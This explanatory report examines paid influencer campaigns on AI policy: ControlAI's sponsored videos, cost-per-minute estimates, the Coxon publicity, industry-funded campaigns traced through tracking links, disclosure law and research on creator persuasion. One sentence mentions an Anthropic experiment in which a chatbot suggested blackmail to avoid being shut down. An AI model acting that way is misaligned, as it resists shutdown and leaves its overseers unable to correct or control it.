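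## ControlAI's sponsored videos

Team Human had no public results as of early December 2026, but ControlAI, a British nonprofit with a staff of about fifteen, had published results from a similar campaign it had been running since 2025. ControlAI pays creators to explain the danger of superintelligence, gives their viewers a link for writing to politicians, and sends its own staff to brief the politicians. Team Human says it paid nobody to sign, but it uses videos to reach lawmakers in much the same way.

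In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, founder Andrea Miotti (2026) argues that countries will not accept the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence until politicians and the public understand the risk, and that this awareness "barely exists". On its page about its US work, ControlAI calls for a global ban on developing superintelligence and declines to support measures that do not reduce the risk of extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres.

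Its request to British politicians is milder. It asks them to sign a short statement that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement doesn't mention a prohibition, so an MP who wanted only licences and safety tests could sign it.

### How a sponsorship runs

Like other AI safety groups, ControlAI has turned to science educators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it paid for an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel. It has also worked with Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers. One of ControlAI's collaborations is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

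It is unclear what ControlAI puts in its brief to a creator, or whether it can demand changes to the script. A sponsorship label doesn't show who approved it either. Green at least did not have to share his sponsor's beliefs. He told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views. This is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't show who had final approval of the SciShow episode. A creator who hopes for another sponsorship can also guess what the sponsor would like without being told.

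The link matters as much as the video, and creators differ in how hard they promote it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who had talked to ControlAI's staff said that a video by Siliconversations, a fairly small channel, led to 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, while ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, led to fewer. The whole point of the Siliconversations video was to get viewers to email their representatives. The commenter thought it led to more emails because it pressed viewers relentlessly to send them, instead of discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link in the comments.

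### Views and letters

ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views from the start of 2025 to April 2026. One paid collaboration had 1.6 million views and the SciShow episode had 1.8 million, roughly 200 and 225 times as many.

Those ratios mainly show that ControlAI had almost no audience of its own. People watched SciShow long before ControlAI paid for an episode, and most of the 1.8 million would probably have watched whatever the channel published that day. ControlAI has worked on at least 14 videos with creators whose channels have over 20 million combined subscribers. The two videos with published figures may well be among the most successful.

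YouTube view counts measure exposure, not whether a video persuaded anyone, and a person who watches twice can count twice. To measure persuasion, researchers have to ask people what they think. The Existential Risk Observatory, another group that warns about AI, has done this with surveys. Its founder reported in the same forum discussion that an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing one of its articles or videos. The group was measuring its own work, but Miotti's summary of ControlAI's results includes no comparable measurement.

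By ControlAI's count, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used its tools to contact their lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. They sent over 160,000 messages, about five each, and ControlAI has since raised the total to 195,000.

Miotti does not separate the people who came from videos from those who came some other way. If all 30,000 had come from the two videos that total 3.4 million views, the rate would be about nine people per 1,000 views. This is a rough upper limit, and the real rate must be lower because there were at least 12 other videos. Siliconversations' higher rate of 2.5% counts emails, and one person can send several. If each person sent five, which is ControlAI's average, the 2,000 emails would have come from about 400 people, or 0.5% of the views.

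### 125 parliamentarians

By 5 May 2026, the date of the latest available count, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*.

The videos seem to have had little to do with politicians signing on to ControlAI's campaign. The figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let its staff comment on a draft, so they are more likely to overstate the campaign's success than to understate it. They report that about three advisers held more than 160 meetings, and that nearly half of the politicians they met who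 had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature.

This comparison may understate the emails' effect a little. An MP who has received forty letters about superintelligence may be more willing to meet ControlAI, though nobody seems to have measured this. If half of 160 meetings succeeded, they produced about 80 signatures, and some of the other 45 politicians who signed may have heard about the subject from constituents. But the emails only became common in the second half of 2025, when the recruiting was well under way.

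lgonza judges that ControlAI recruited quickly, gaining 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, has averaged about 45 a year since 2020. lgonza rates the two campaigns' requests as equally demanding, which seems generous to ControlAI because Zero Hour asked politicians to back a particular bill.

lgonza also points to Greenpeace, which collected 223,737 pledges from British voters but got only about 10,000 emails sent to candidates. The lesson drawn is that public support is hard to convert into commitments from politicians, and that ControlAI avoids the problem by talking to politicians directly. This is a good argument for ControlAI's meetings and a rather bad one for its videos, or for Team Human. One of lgonza's other cases points the other way. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a campaign that got around 200,000 people to write to their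 MPs. In the end 412 MPs signed a motion in support, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. By then, however, most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

ControlAI has since moved from statements to legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026) quotes TIME's report that ControlAI wrote a British bill in September and "consulted on" the American one. Both bills would ban superintelligence; Sobel is sponsoring the first and Senator Sanders the second. A small organisation has done well to get that far in under two years, but anyone can draft a bill, and a backbencher's bill seldom passes without the government's support.

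### What a minute of attention costs

Miotti gives no cost for any of the videos. The best available guide is a rough estimate of market prices in the forum discussion by a YouTuber, apparently Team Human's co-founder Drew Spartz. He thought a sponsorship would bring in $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views, or three to seven cents a view, but warned that the range was uncertain. At that price, ControlAI's two big videos would have cost $102,000 to $238,000 together, though it may have paid much less or much more.

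The discussion was about an attempt to compare such costs properly. On 12 September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which they hoped would be the start of a GiveWell for AI safety. (GiveWell estimates how much good charities do per dollar.) They begin with the total time people spent watching a channel, which is the number of views times the length of the video times the share of it that an average viewer watches. Where creators did not supply their own data, the share was usually assumed to be 33%. They then multiply the minutes by three weights:

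- Audience: how much it matters to reach these viewers, with 1 for an average person anywhere in the world and perhaps a billion for an audience consisting only of the American president.
- Fidelity: how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years.
- Alignment: how far the message is the one the donor wants to spread, from 1 down to −1 for the exact opposite.

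Finally, Abramovitch and Chen divide by the cost, including a fair wage for anyone who worked unpaid. On this measure, they find that good AI safety channels deliver 150 to 300 minutes per dollar, and they compare this with other ways of buying attention.

| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar | Weighted for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels | 150–300 | Yes |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | About 8, or 24 with a weight for its American audience | Only the second figure |
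| Paying people an average world income to watch | 10 | No |
| Advertising existing videos on YouTube | About 8 | No |

Sponsoring someone else's video could be almost as cheap as running a good channel. If people watch five minutes of a 15-minute video about AI, a sponsor paying three to seven cents a view gets between 71 and 167 minutes of viewing per dollar, before any weighting. If the sponsor gets only one minute in a video about something else, the range falls to between 14 and 33 minutes per dollar.

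The weights are the weakest part of the method because small changes in judgement affect the result more than anything else. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence, has 507,000 views. If people watched a third of it on average, and its $20,000 prize covered the cost, it delivered 228 minutes of viewing per dollar. Abramovitch gave the YouTube channel The Inside View a combined weight of 0.2, while its owner, Michael Trazzi, thought it deserved 2.7. Applied to the film, Abramovitch's weight gives 46 minutes per dollar and Trazzi's gives 616.

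Abramovitch weighted Miles's audience at 12 and Rational Animations' at 4, largely because he had asked about fifty people to name AI safety YouTubers and all of them thought of Miles first. He met most of them at Mox, a gathering place for people interested in AI safety, and at a regular social event. He acknowledged that this favoured the tastes of San Francisco and AI safety circles. Asking them might be a sensible way to find channels that recruit researchers, which was one of his concerns, but ControlAI needs constituents who will write to an MP. A retired teacher in a marginal seat may be more useful to it than a gifted computer science student who can't vote there.

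Treating all minutes alike causes another problem. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The method scores the second higher, at 240 million minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video, and that he would rather have five or six million people watch an hour-long video than 100 million watch a two-minute one.

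Some of the data was also wrong. The viewing time for Trazzi's TikTok videos was about ten times the figure used in the estimate, and correcting it raised his result from 18 unweighted minutes per dollar to 160. Miles calculated that the estimate understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least twelve, partly because it left out his appearances on another channel, Computerphile. Chen replied that the estimate of Miles's costs was meant to include unpaid work.

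Abramovitch presented all this as a first attempt that should not cause large shifts in funding. But people raising money can use such numbers. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises a paid three-month programme for twenty creators as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing.

### The charge of manufactured alarm

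David Sacks blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. On this account, people would worry much less if rich donors did not pay others to frighten them.

Some of the facts support him. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions before the movement turned to creators. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's impact on society, so the money changed what they talked about.

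Frightening videos also do better. Spartz told the fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found in Anthropic's own paper. It then got 10 million views.

Ji objects that neither sponsor's press materials mentioned ControlAI's part in the two bills, though Sobel did thank ControlAI in the House of Commons. Outside groups often draft bills, and the text is public whoever wrote it, but a voter deciding how seriously to take a bill would probably like to know that an outside group had a part in it.

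### Who publicised Jacob Coxon?

The accusation became much louder after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher Just Got a Lot More Complicated* (2026) quoted Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, who thought the resignation looked like the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer's evidence was that three prominent advocates of AI regulation had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, although Coxon's account had almost no followers. Coxon had also received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to AI safety. The blogger amuse added in *Follow the Power* that The Wall Street Journal had published its story about 18 minutes before the post appeared.

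This shows that Coxon planned his announcement and had sympathetic contacts, which is normal for someone who takes a story to a newspaper, but it doesn't show that an organisation planned it with him. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", Coxon answered "Not at all."

Two weeks later, Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, contradicted him. It reported in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews. It had two sources and an email, dated the same day as the Fox interview, in which the firm tried to arrange another. DEY. has represented Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, and has advised MIRI, the research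 institute he founded. One source said the firm had booked Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

Neither Coxon nor DEY. responded to Pirate Wires' request for comment. Coxon told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it, according to RedState. The email is from the day after, so it does not contradict this. A firm might have stepped in once the post had spread and reporters were calling. But the email is hard to reconcile with "Not at all", and if the story about Soares, which has one anonymous source, is true, DEY. knew what was coming.

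Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR Firm* pointed out that Pirate Wires did not dispute what Coxon said about AI. These reports don't connect ControlAI or CAIS to his publicity, or show who paid DEY. Help with booking interviews also can't explain most of the attention, since his thread drew more than 170 million views, fifty times as many as ControlAI's two big videos.

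### Did the money create the concern?

Defenders of the sponsorships can answer that creators choose their subjects and that people were already worried about AI. The first point is only partly right because of the fellowship's 60% rule, but some creators do seem to keep their own interests. Janet Oganah, a fellow, mostly talks about AI and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women. On his personal channel, Green did unsponsored interviews with Senator Sanders, critics of AI hype, and a co-author of a book predicting human extinction.

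The second point is stronger, but whether it holds depends on which concern is meant. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. If donors had manufactured the public's unease, they would presumably have produced more of the fear they were paying for. Most people, however, were not thinking about extinction, and ControlAI openly intends to change that. Whether this is manufacturing alarm or giving a warning depends on whether the danger is real, and payment records cannot establish that.

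AI companies also have access to government. According to lgonza, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI. The comparison exaggerates the gap in access because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary MPs and peers rather than ministers.

Critics also suspect that the donors want rules that would favour Anthropic. Ji writes that ControlAI's only publicly named funder led Anthropic's first large investment round, and amuse identifies the leader of that round as Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. This is a conflict of interest worth disclosing. But amuse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's posts, and banning superintelligence would be unlikely to enrich the owners of a company that is trying to build it. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the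 three advocates who quickly shared Coxon's post, told the Inquirer there was a real risk that many people in AI safety were "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt those companies too much.

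## Industry-funded influencer campaigns

Supporters of lighter rules for AI also pay creators. The best-documented example is Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation of AI. Companies prefer one set of rules to fifty, but Congress had not passed a general AI law, so overriding the states would also have left companies with few rules at all, at least for a while.

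### Who funds Build American AI

Leading the Future has raised at least $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The Texas Tribune (2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, among its backers. The super PAC supports candidates through affiliates, whose advertisements might not mention AI. One affiliate, American Mission, promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The closest it came to mentioning AI was citing his support for investing in technology to "defeat China".

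Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so unlike a super PAC, it does not have to name its donors. Groups that spend on elections without naming their donors are called "dark money" groups. In federal records, Transformer found only one payment to Build American AI by the end of 2025, $500,000 from the super PAC Leading the Future. The rest of its money could have come from Leading the Future later or from anyone else.

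Some of the industry's money supports stricter AI rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, gave to political groups before the midterms. Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which wants stricter rules and presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech".

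### Lifestyle posts, then China

In 2026 WIRED found that Build American AI had paid for a social media campaign in two phases. In the first, influencers who normally post about family routines or personal productivity spoke well of American AI. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of the findings, gives the example of Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers on Instagram. On 1 April she posted that the country should invest in American technology to keep its lead in innovation and create jobs. She marked the post as an advertisement but did not say who paid for it. By the time The Insider checked, the post had been edited to add a line after the label about being proud to work with Build American AI.

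In the second phase, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological progress as a threat to Americans. In one script the agencies suggested, the speaker has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI. She fears that China could get her data, her children's data, and jobs that belong in America, and she says she is on the American team. Influencers could deliver such lines while cooking or looking after children, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

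The script's argument is weak. A Chinese lead in AI would not by itself give Beijing a family's data, because that depends mostly on which apps the family uses and how secure they are. American AI can also replace American workers. But viewers are unlikely to examine the script closely when they hear it between two recipes from a parent they have followed for years.

WIRED learned about the offers from an employee of the marketing agency SM4 and from several popular creators who had received them. Some creators refused because they were uncomfortable with the emphasis on China or did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages. It is unclear how many accepted. The $5,000 price was not extravagant, as it would buy between 71,000 and 167,000 views at Drew Spartz's estimate of three to seven cents a view for YouTube sponsorships.

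OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had not given them money or other support. Palantir also denied funding them. Both denials are compatible with the donor records, because Brockman gave his own money and Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is backing the super PAC personally. The difference between a personal donation and a company one may not matter much to a viewer who wants to know whose interests a video serves. WIRED could not get a comment from Perplexity or Andreessen Horowitz.

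### Supporters at about a dollar each

Build American AI says more than 500,000 people have joined it as "grassroots" supporters, and the leaders of Leading the Future later said the number was close to a million. Transformer found that the group had apparently recruited most of the first 500,000 through advertisements on Google and Meta. The ads asked people to leave their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China". By early March, the ads had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and had 10 to 12 million views.

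If all 500,000 supporters came from the advertisements, each cost $1.00 to $1.20. At that price, anyone could buy 30,000 petition signatures for $30,000 to $36,000. Team Human's total will therefore be hard to interpret unless the organisers disclose whether they advertised for signatures.

Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, dismissed the list as "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never delivers. The list may still be useful. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, a group created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. That group graded candidates and got supporters to call Congress. Few of its members became effective organisers, but politicians began to hear about "crypto voters" instead of a few rich executives.

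Some of the apparent support may have been fake. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked Leading the Future to anonymous accounts that mocked its opponents. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed for incorporation in July 2025. It posted ordinary jokes until October, when Build American AI began to campaign publicly. Then it switched to posting about AI and started arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-described AI sceptic who had begun posting about AI on the same day. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish who ran either account.

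### Following the links

Tyler Johnston, who co-wrote that article, runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies and campaigns for AI safety. On 16 November 2026 it published stronger evidence about a different group of influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely been paid" to promote articles over more than a year. Most of the articles favoured the AI industry. Some defended the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers" or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". The campaigns apparently went through Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now director of the FBI, posted the firm's links until November 2024.

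The author, Philip Dowdell, traced the campaigns through shortened web links. A reader who clicked on one usually passed through an address at mycreator.studio, too quickly to notice, before reaching the article. The address contained a code for the creator and another for the campaign, so whoever ran it could count the clicks each creator produced. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links. Most had nothing to do with AI, but the rest included posts from at least two dozen AI campaigns, each promoting a different page.

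He then had to show that mycreator.studio belonged to Urban Legend's system. Many of its links ended at pages whose web addresses named "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor, and every address that named a source included Urban Legend. In 2022 WIRED identified a different link address that the firm used, and those links were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. One of the creators using them confirmed to WIRED that they worked with Urban Legend. The firm's behaviour in November also fits. After the Midas Project had contacted the firm, influencers' new links were using a new redirect address the day after it appeared, according to Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China*.

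The tracking links are very good evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, but slightly weaker evidence that it paid every influencer. Dowdell found the firm's terms of service in archived code from December 2023. Under those terms, creators earn fees for "conversions", which can be clicks, sign-ups or donations. The terms may have changed since, and an influencer whose link nobody clicked might have earned nothing. Still, it is hard to think of another reason 80 people would share links with individual tracking codes from a marketing firm. One of them, Kaya Jones, had posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer" with a referral link to Urban Legend.

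### Who hired Urban Legend?

The links reveal much less about the clients. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, which is direct evidence of the client only for that campaign. Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, another nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. David Sacks, who blames rich donors for public fear of AI, welcomed the group when it launched in March 2026. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group's website had briefly included pages describing concerns about jobs, energy use and safety as "hoaxes".

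Innovation Council Action had reportedly planned to spend $100 million. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group and no advertisements on Meta or Google. This is only weak evidence that the group hadn't hired influencers, because such payments would not normally appear in those records.

Nvidia stood to profit from the chip sales, but the Trump administration, which had approved them, also stood to gain politically. The Midas Project found no conclusive evidence that Nvidia was involved, as TechRadar pointed out in *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation*. Cybernews went too far in writing that AI industry groups had "paid them all". Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI, presumably because Urban Legend works for many clients who disagree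 with one another. Urban Legend declined to comment to the Midas Project. TechRadar reported that Nvidia, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action did not respond to requests for comment.

Someone had probably paid for several of the articles as well. The website Trending Politics filed four of its five articles under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours. A reader could therefore have mistaken a paid post linking to a paid article for an influencer recommending journalism.

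According to Cybernews, the influencers who promoted the chip sales have about 14 million followers, less than 5% of Team Human's advertised total. Both figures probably count many people more than once. But the campaigns did not need a mass audience. Several Republican lawmakers opposed the sales, and the Midas Project thinks the campaigns aimed to convince them that Trump's own supporters were in favour.

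In an earlier case, conservative influencers began attacking a Republican bill that would let Congress review exports of advanced chips on 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved the H200 sales. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* suggested that the posts were paid for because they were so alike. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation also noted the similarity, and counted seven accounts claiming that the bill "strips Trump" of power. Similar wording is much weaker evidence of payment than a tracked link, since political commentators often copy one another for free. The activist Laura Loomer also made an odd argument, calling the bill "pro-China sabotage" because a Democratic Congress might use it to approve chip sales to China, even though Trump had just approved such sales himself.

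### Advertising the products

AI companies also pay creators to advertise chatbots and other tools. Reported deals are worth $400,000 to $600,000 each, the price of 80 to 120 of the TikTok videos about China. This is ordinary marketing, but a creator who earns that much from an AI company has a reason not to sign a petition against the pace of AI development, even if the contract never mentions politics.

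Some creators turn down industry-funded campaigns, though not necessarily on principle. Those whose audiences dislike AI have a commercial reason to refuse, as Hank Green's trouble over using AI for research suggests.

### When American law requires a label

If an AI company pays a creator to recommend its chatbot, the creator has to disclose the payment in a way that viewers will notice and understand. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, calls such a payment a "material connection", meaning a relationship that viewers would not expect and that could affect how much they trust the recommendation. Free products are also material connections. For a video, the disclosure has to be in the video itself, since many people never open the description. The company is supposed to tell its creators about these duties and check that they comply,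 and the FTC can act against the company, its agency or the creator.

If a nonprofit paid the same creator $10,000 to say that America must beat China at AI, nothing would be for sale. The FTC's powers concern commerce, and American courts protect political speech much more strongly than advertising. The FTC also has little authority over nonprofits, except those that work for their members' profit, such as trade associations.

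The FTC might still be able to act in some cases. Its endorsement guidance covers praise for companies and industries as well as products. In November 2023, its staff sent warning letters to two trade associations and a dozen health influencers over videos that defended the sweetener aspartame or encouraged people to eat sugar. Among other things, staff objected to labels that did not clearly identify the sponsor. Strahle's original post had the same problem. But a message about beating China is more plainly political than one about sweeteners, so the FTC would find it harder to act against.

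Election law covers some of the messages that the FTC can't reach. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires advertisements to say who paid for them if they come from a political committee or urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate. A video that only praises American AI meets neither condition. Even if a video is about a candidate, the FEC's internet advertising rules do not clearly require a label when a creator posts it on their own account. A super PAC would have to report the payment, but viewers might not see any disclosure.

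The report may not be very informative either. The Campaign Legal Center has complained to the FEC about American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs that Leading the Future largely finances. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes the allegation that they sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. If the allegation is true, the public can see that a super PAC spent the money but not who finally received it, and some of the recipients could be influencers.

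Federal lobbying law has a similar gap. Organisations must report what they spend on lobbying officials directly, but not what they spend on persuading the public to write to those officials. ControlAI's videos and Team Human's petition both benefit from this gap.

TikTok has long banned paid political content, including payments to creators, though it would have to decide whether a video about AI and China counts as political. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and then shows viewers a notice that does not name the sponsor.

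### One checklist for three campaigns

The same five questions apply to Build American AI, ControlAI and Team Human. The answers for Build American AI cover only the campaign that WIRED reported, because the group's connection to most of Urban Legend's work is uncertain.

| Question | Build American AI | ControlAI | Team Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the campaign pay creators? | Yes | Yes | No, according to the campaign |
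| Could viewers see the payment? | On some posts | Unclear for the full set of videos | No payment to show; creators must label CAIS's separate sponsorships |
| Could viewers see who was behind it? | Often not | Yes, at least if they followed the link | Yes, on the petition page |
| Who wrote the words? | Agencies suggested scripts | Unclear who had final approval | Organisers wrote the petition; creators presumably wrote their own videos |
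| Are the funder's own donors public? | Only for the money that came through the super PAC | One named funder | No donor named for the campaign |

Build American AI does worst on the third question, which probably matters most to viewers. A viewer who sees "ad" on a post about American innovation knows that someone paid for it, but might guess that the sponsor was a phone company. ControlAI has less reason to hide its involvement, since it wants viewers to use its tools for writing to politicians. It could settle the question about scripts by publishing its instructions to creators.

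Team Human does best on payment, provided its own account is accurate, though some signers may also have taken one of CAIS's separate sponsorships.

None of the three initiatives discloses its donors well. Leading the Future is a super PAC and has to disclose its contributors, so the public knows more about who finances it than about who paid for CAIS's October initiatives.

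## Whether creators and signatures change minds and laws

For the October initiatives to work, people have to watch a creator's video, change their view of AI, come to care about it more than about other issues, and do something a legislator will notice, and the legislator then has to act. Researchers have tested most of these steps, though seldom with AI as the subject. They have fairly good evidence that creators can shift opinions, but hardly any that creators make people care more about an issue or act on it.

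### Five months of following creators

The best experiment on creators took place during the 2024 American election campaign. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. In August they randomly assigned some of them to follow five creators until late December. Some followed creators who mostly comment on politics from the left. Others followed creators who mostly post about topics like food, fashion or celebrities but occasionally explain a policy issue from a progressive angle, or creators with almost no political content. Another group received progressive messages by text and email, and a control group received nothing.

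A recommendation alone did not make people watch much, so the researchers paid some participants, who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about non-political details in the videos. These participants watched 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group, and the main results are about them.

Just before the election, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views that were 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who followed non-political creators. A shift of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of a group past about 4% of the others. By January the difference in stated views had disappeared, but a difference in charity choices remained. When participants chose charities to receive $100, 61% of the control group picked at least one liberal cause, and followers of the mostly apolitical progressive creators were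 about 13 percentage points more likely to do so.

The result for policy views depends on the comparison group. Followers of progressive creators showed no detectable change compared with the control group, which received nothing. Followers of non-political creators moved to the right, perhaps because they spent more time on social media and saw more conservative material there than they were used to. The progressive creators may therefore have offset a rightward shift as much as they changed anyone's mind. Chmel and colleagues also tested many outcomes at once, and after correcting for this, they put the chance that their results on attitudes are false positives as high as 30%. They are much more confident about the donations and about a gain in political knowledge.

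The outcomes that did not change matter more for Team Human. Followers gave the creators' issues no higher priority than before. They were no more likely to register, vote or go to a protest, and the data rule out an increase in participation of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. Turnout in 2024 was unusually high, so there were fewer people left to mobilise. Signing a petition is also much easier than attending a protest, and fans who would never protest may happily sign. But the results don't support a campaign's hope that signers will go on to make calls and write letters.

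The participants also saw far more political content than a Team Human fan is likely to see. They watched around 70 videos by their five creators. About a fifth of the mostly apolitical creators' videos were political, so their viewers saw roughly 14 political videos each, whereas many fans will see a single appeal about AI. A month-long experiment with college students, cited in the paper, found no change in attitudes.

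In Team Human's favour, its viewers chose their creators, often years ago, and probably trust them more than a study participant trusts a stranger after a few weeks of paid viewing. For this reason, Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be too low. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* gives some evidence that long exposure matters. When users of X were paid to stop following such influencers, their feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months.

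### Creators who seldom mention politics

Team Human relies on people who make videos about animals, weightlifting and Minecraft, so it needs mostly non-political creators to be persuasive. In the 2024 experiment, such creators moved policy views about as far as political commentators did, although only 20% of their videos were political, compared with 77% of the commentators'. Each of their political videos therefore seems to have had several times the effect of a commentator's. Participants also rated the mostly non-political creators as more informative and trustworthy.

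This is encouraging for Team Human, but the researchers calculated the effect per video rather than testing it. They did not randomly vary how many political videos a creator made. The first few videos on a subject may have most of the effect, whoever makes them. If so, the commentators would have looked just as efficient if they had published less. The commentators were also better at changing people's opinions of the parties and candidates.

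The creators in the experiment introduced politics gently. The mostly apolitical ones were all fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten fact-checked videos over a year, on issues they chose and in their own style. Managers of the initiative are among the paper's co-authors, though they had no access to the data. Team Human's creators ask for a signature, which is more abrupt. Chmel and colleagues mention a study by Kim and York, which found that Instagram influencers' most loyal followers drew back when the influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began. AI divides audiences much less than that war does, so Rober or Zamolo would probably lose few fans over one video, but a creator who returned to the subject every week would risk losing more.

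People who received a short summary of the same issues by text and email every two weeks, with no creator involved, also gave more to liberal causes. The effect was surprisingly large, roughly half that of following creators. Such messages cost almost nothing to send, so Team Human's email list could be one of its more valuable assets.

### Experiments on AI risk

None of this research concerned AI, and there is much less evidence on messages about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The researchers asked the audience before and after the talk how great they thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority the risk deserved. They wanted to know whether people new to the subject changed their views more than people who already knew it, and noted how little research existed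 on this.

A survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on human extinction can record first reactions, but it can't establish much about YouTube viewers. People who attend such a talk are an unusual audience, and they may give the answer that seems polite to the speaker they have just heard. The survey also has no comparison group. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys of people who saw its material don't show how many of those who changed their minds had changed back a month later.

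A trial of a creator's video about AI, with a comparison group and a follow-up after several months, would be far better evidence. Neither Team Human nor ControlAI appears to have published one.

### Most voters already agreed

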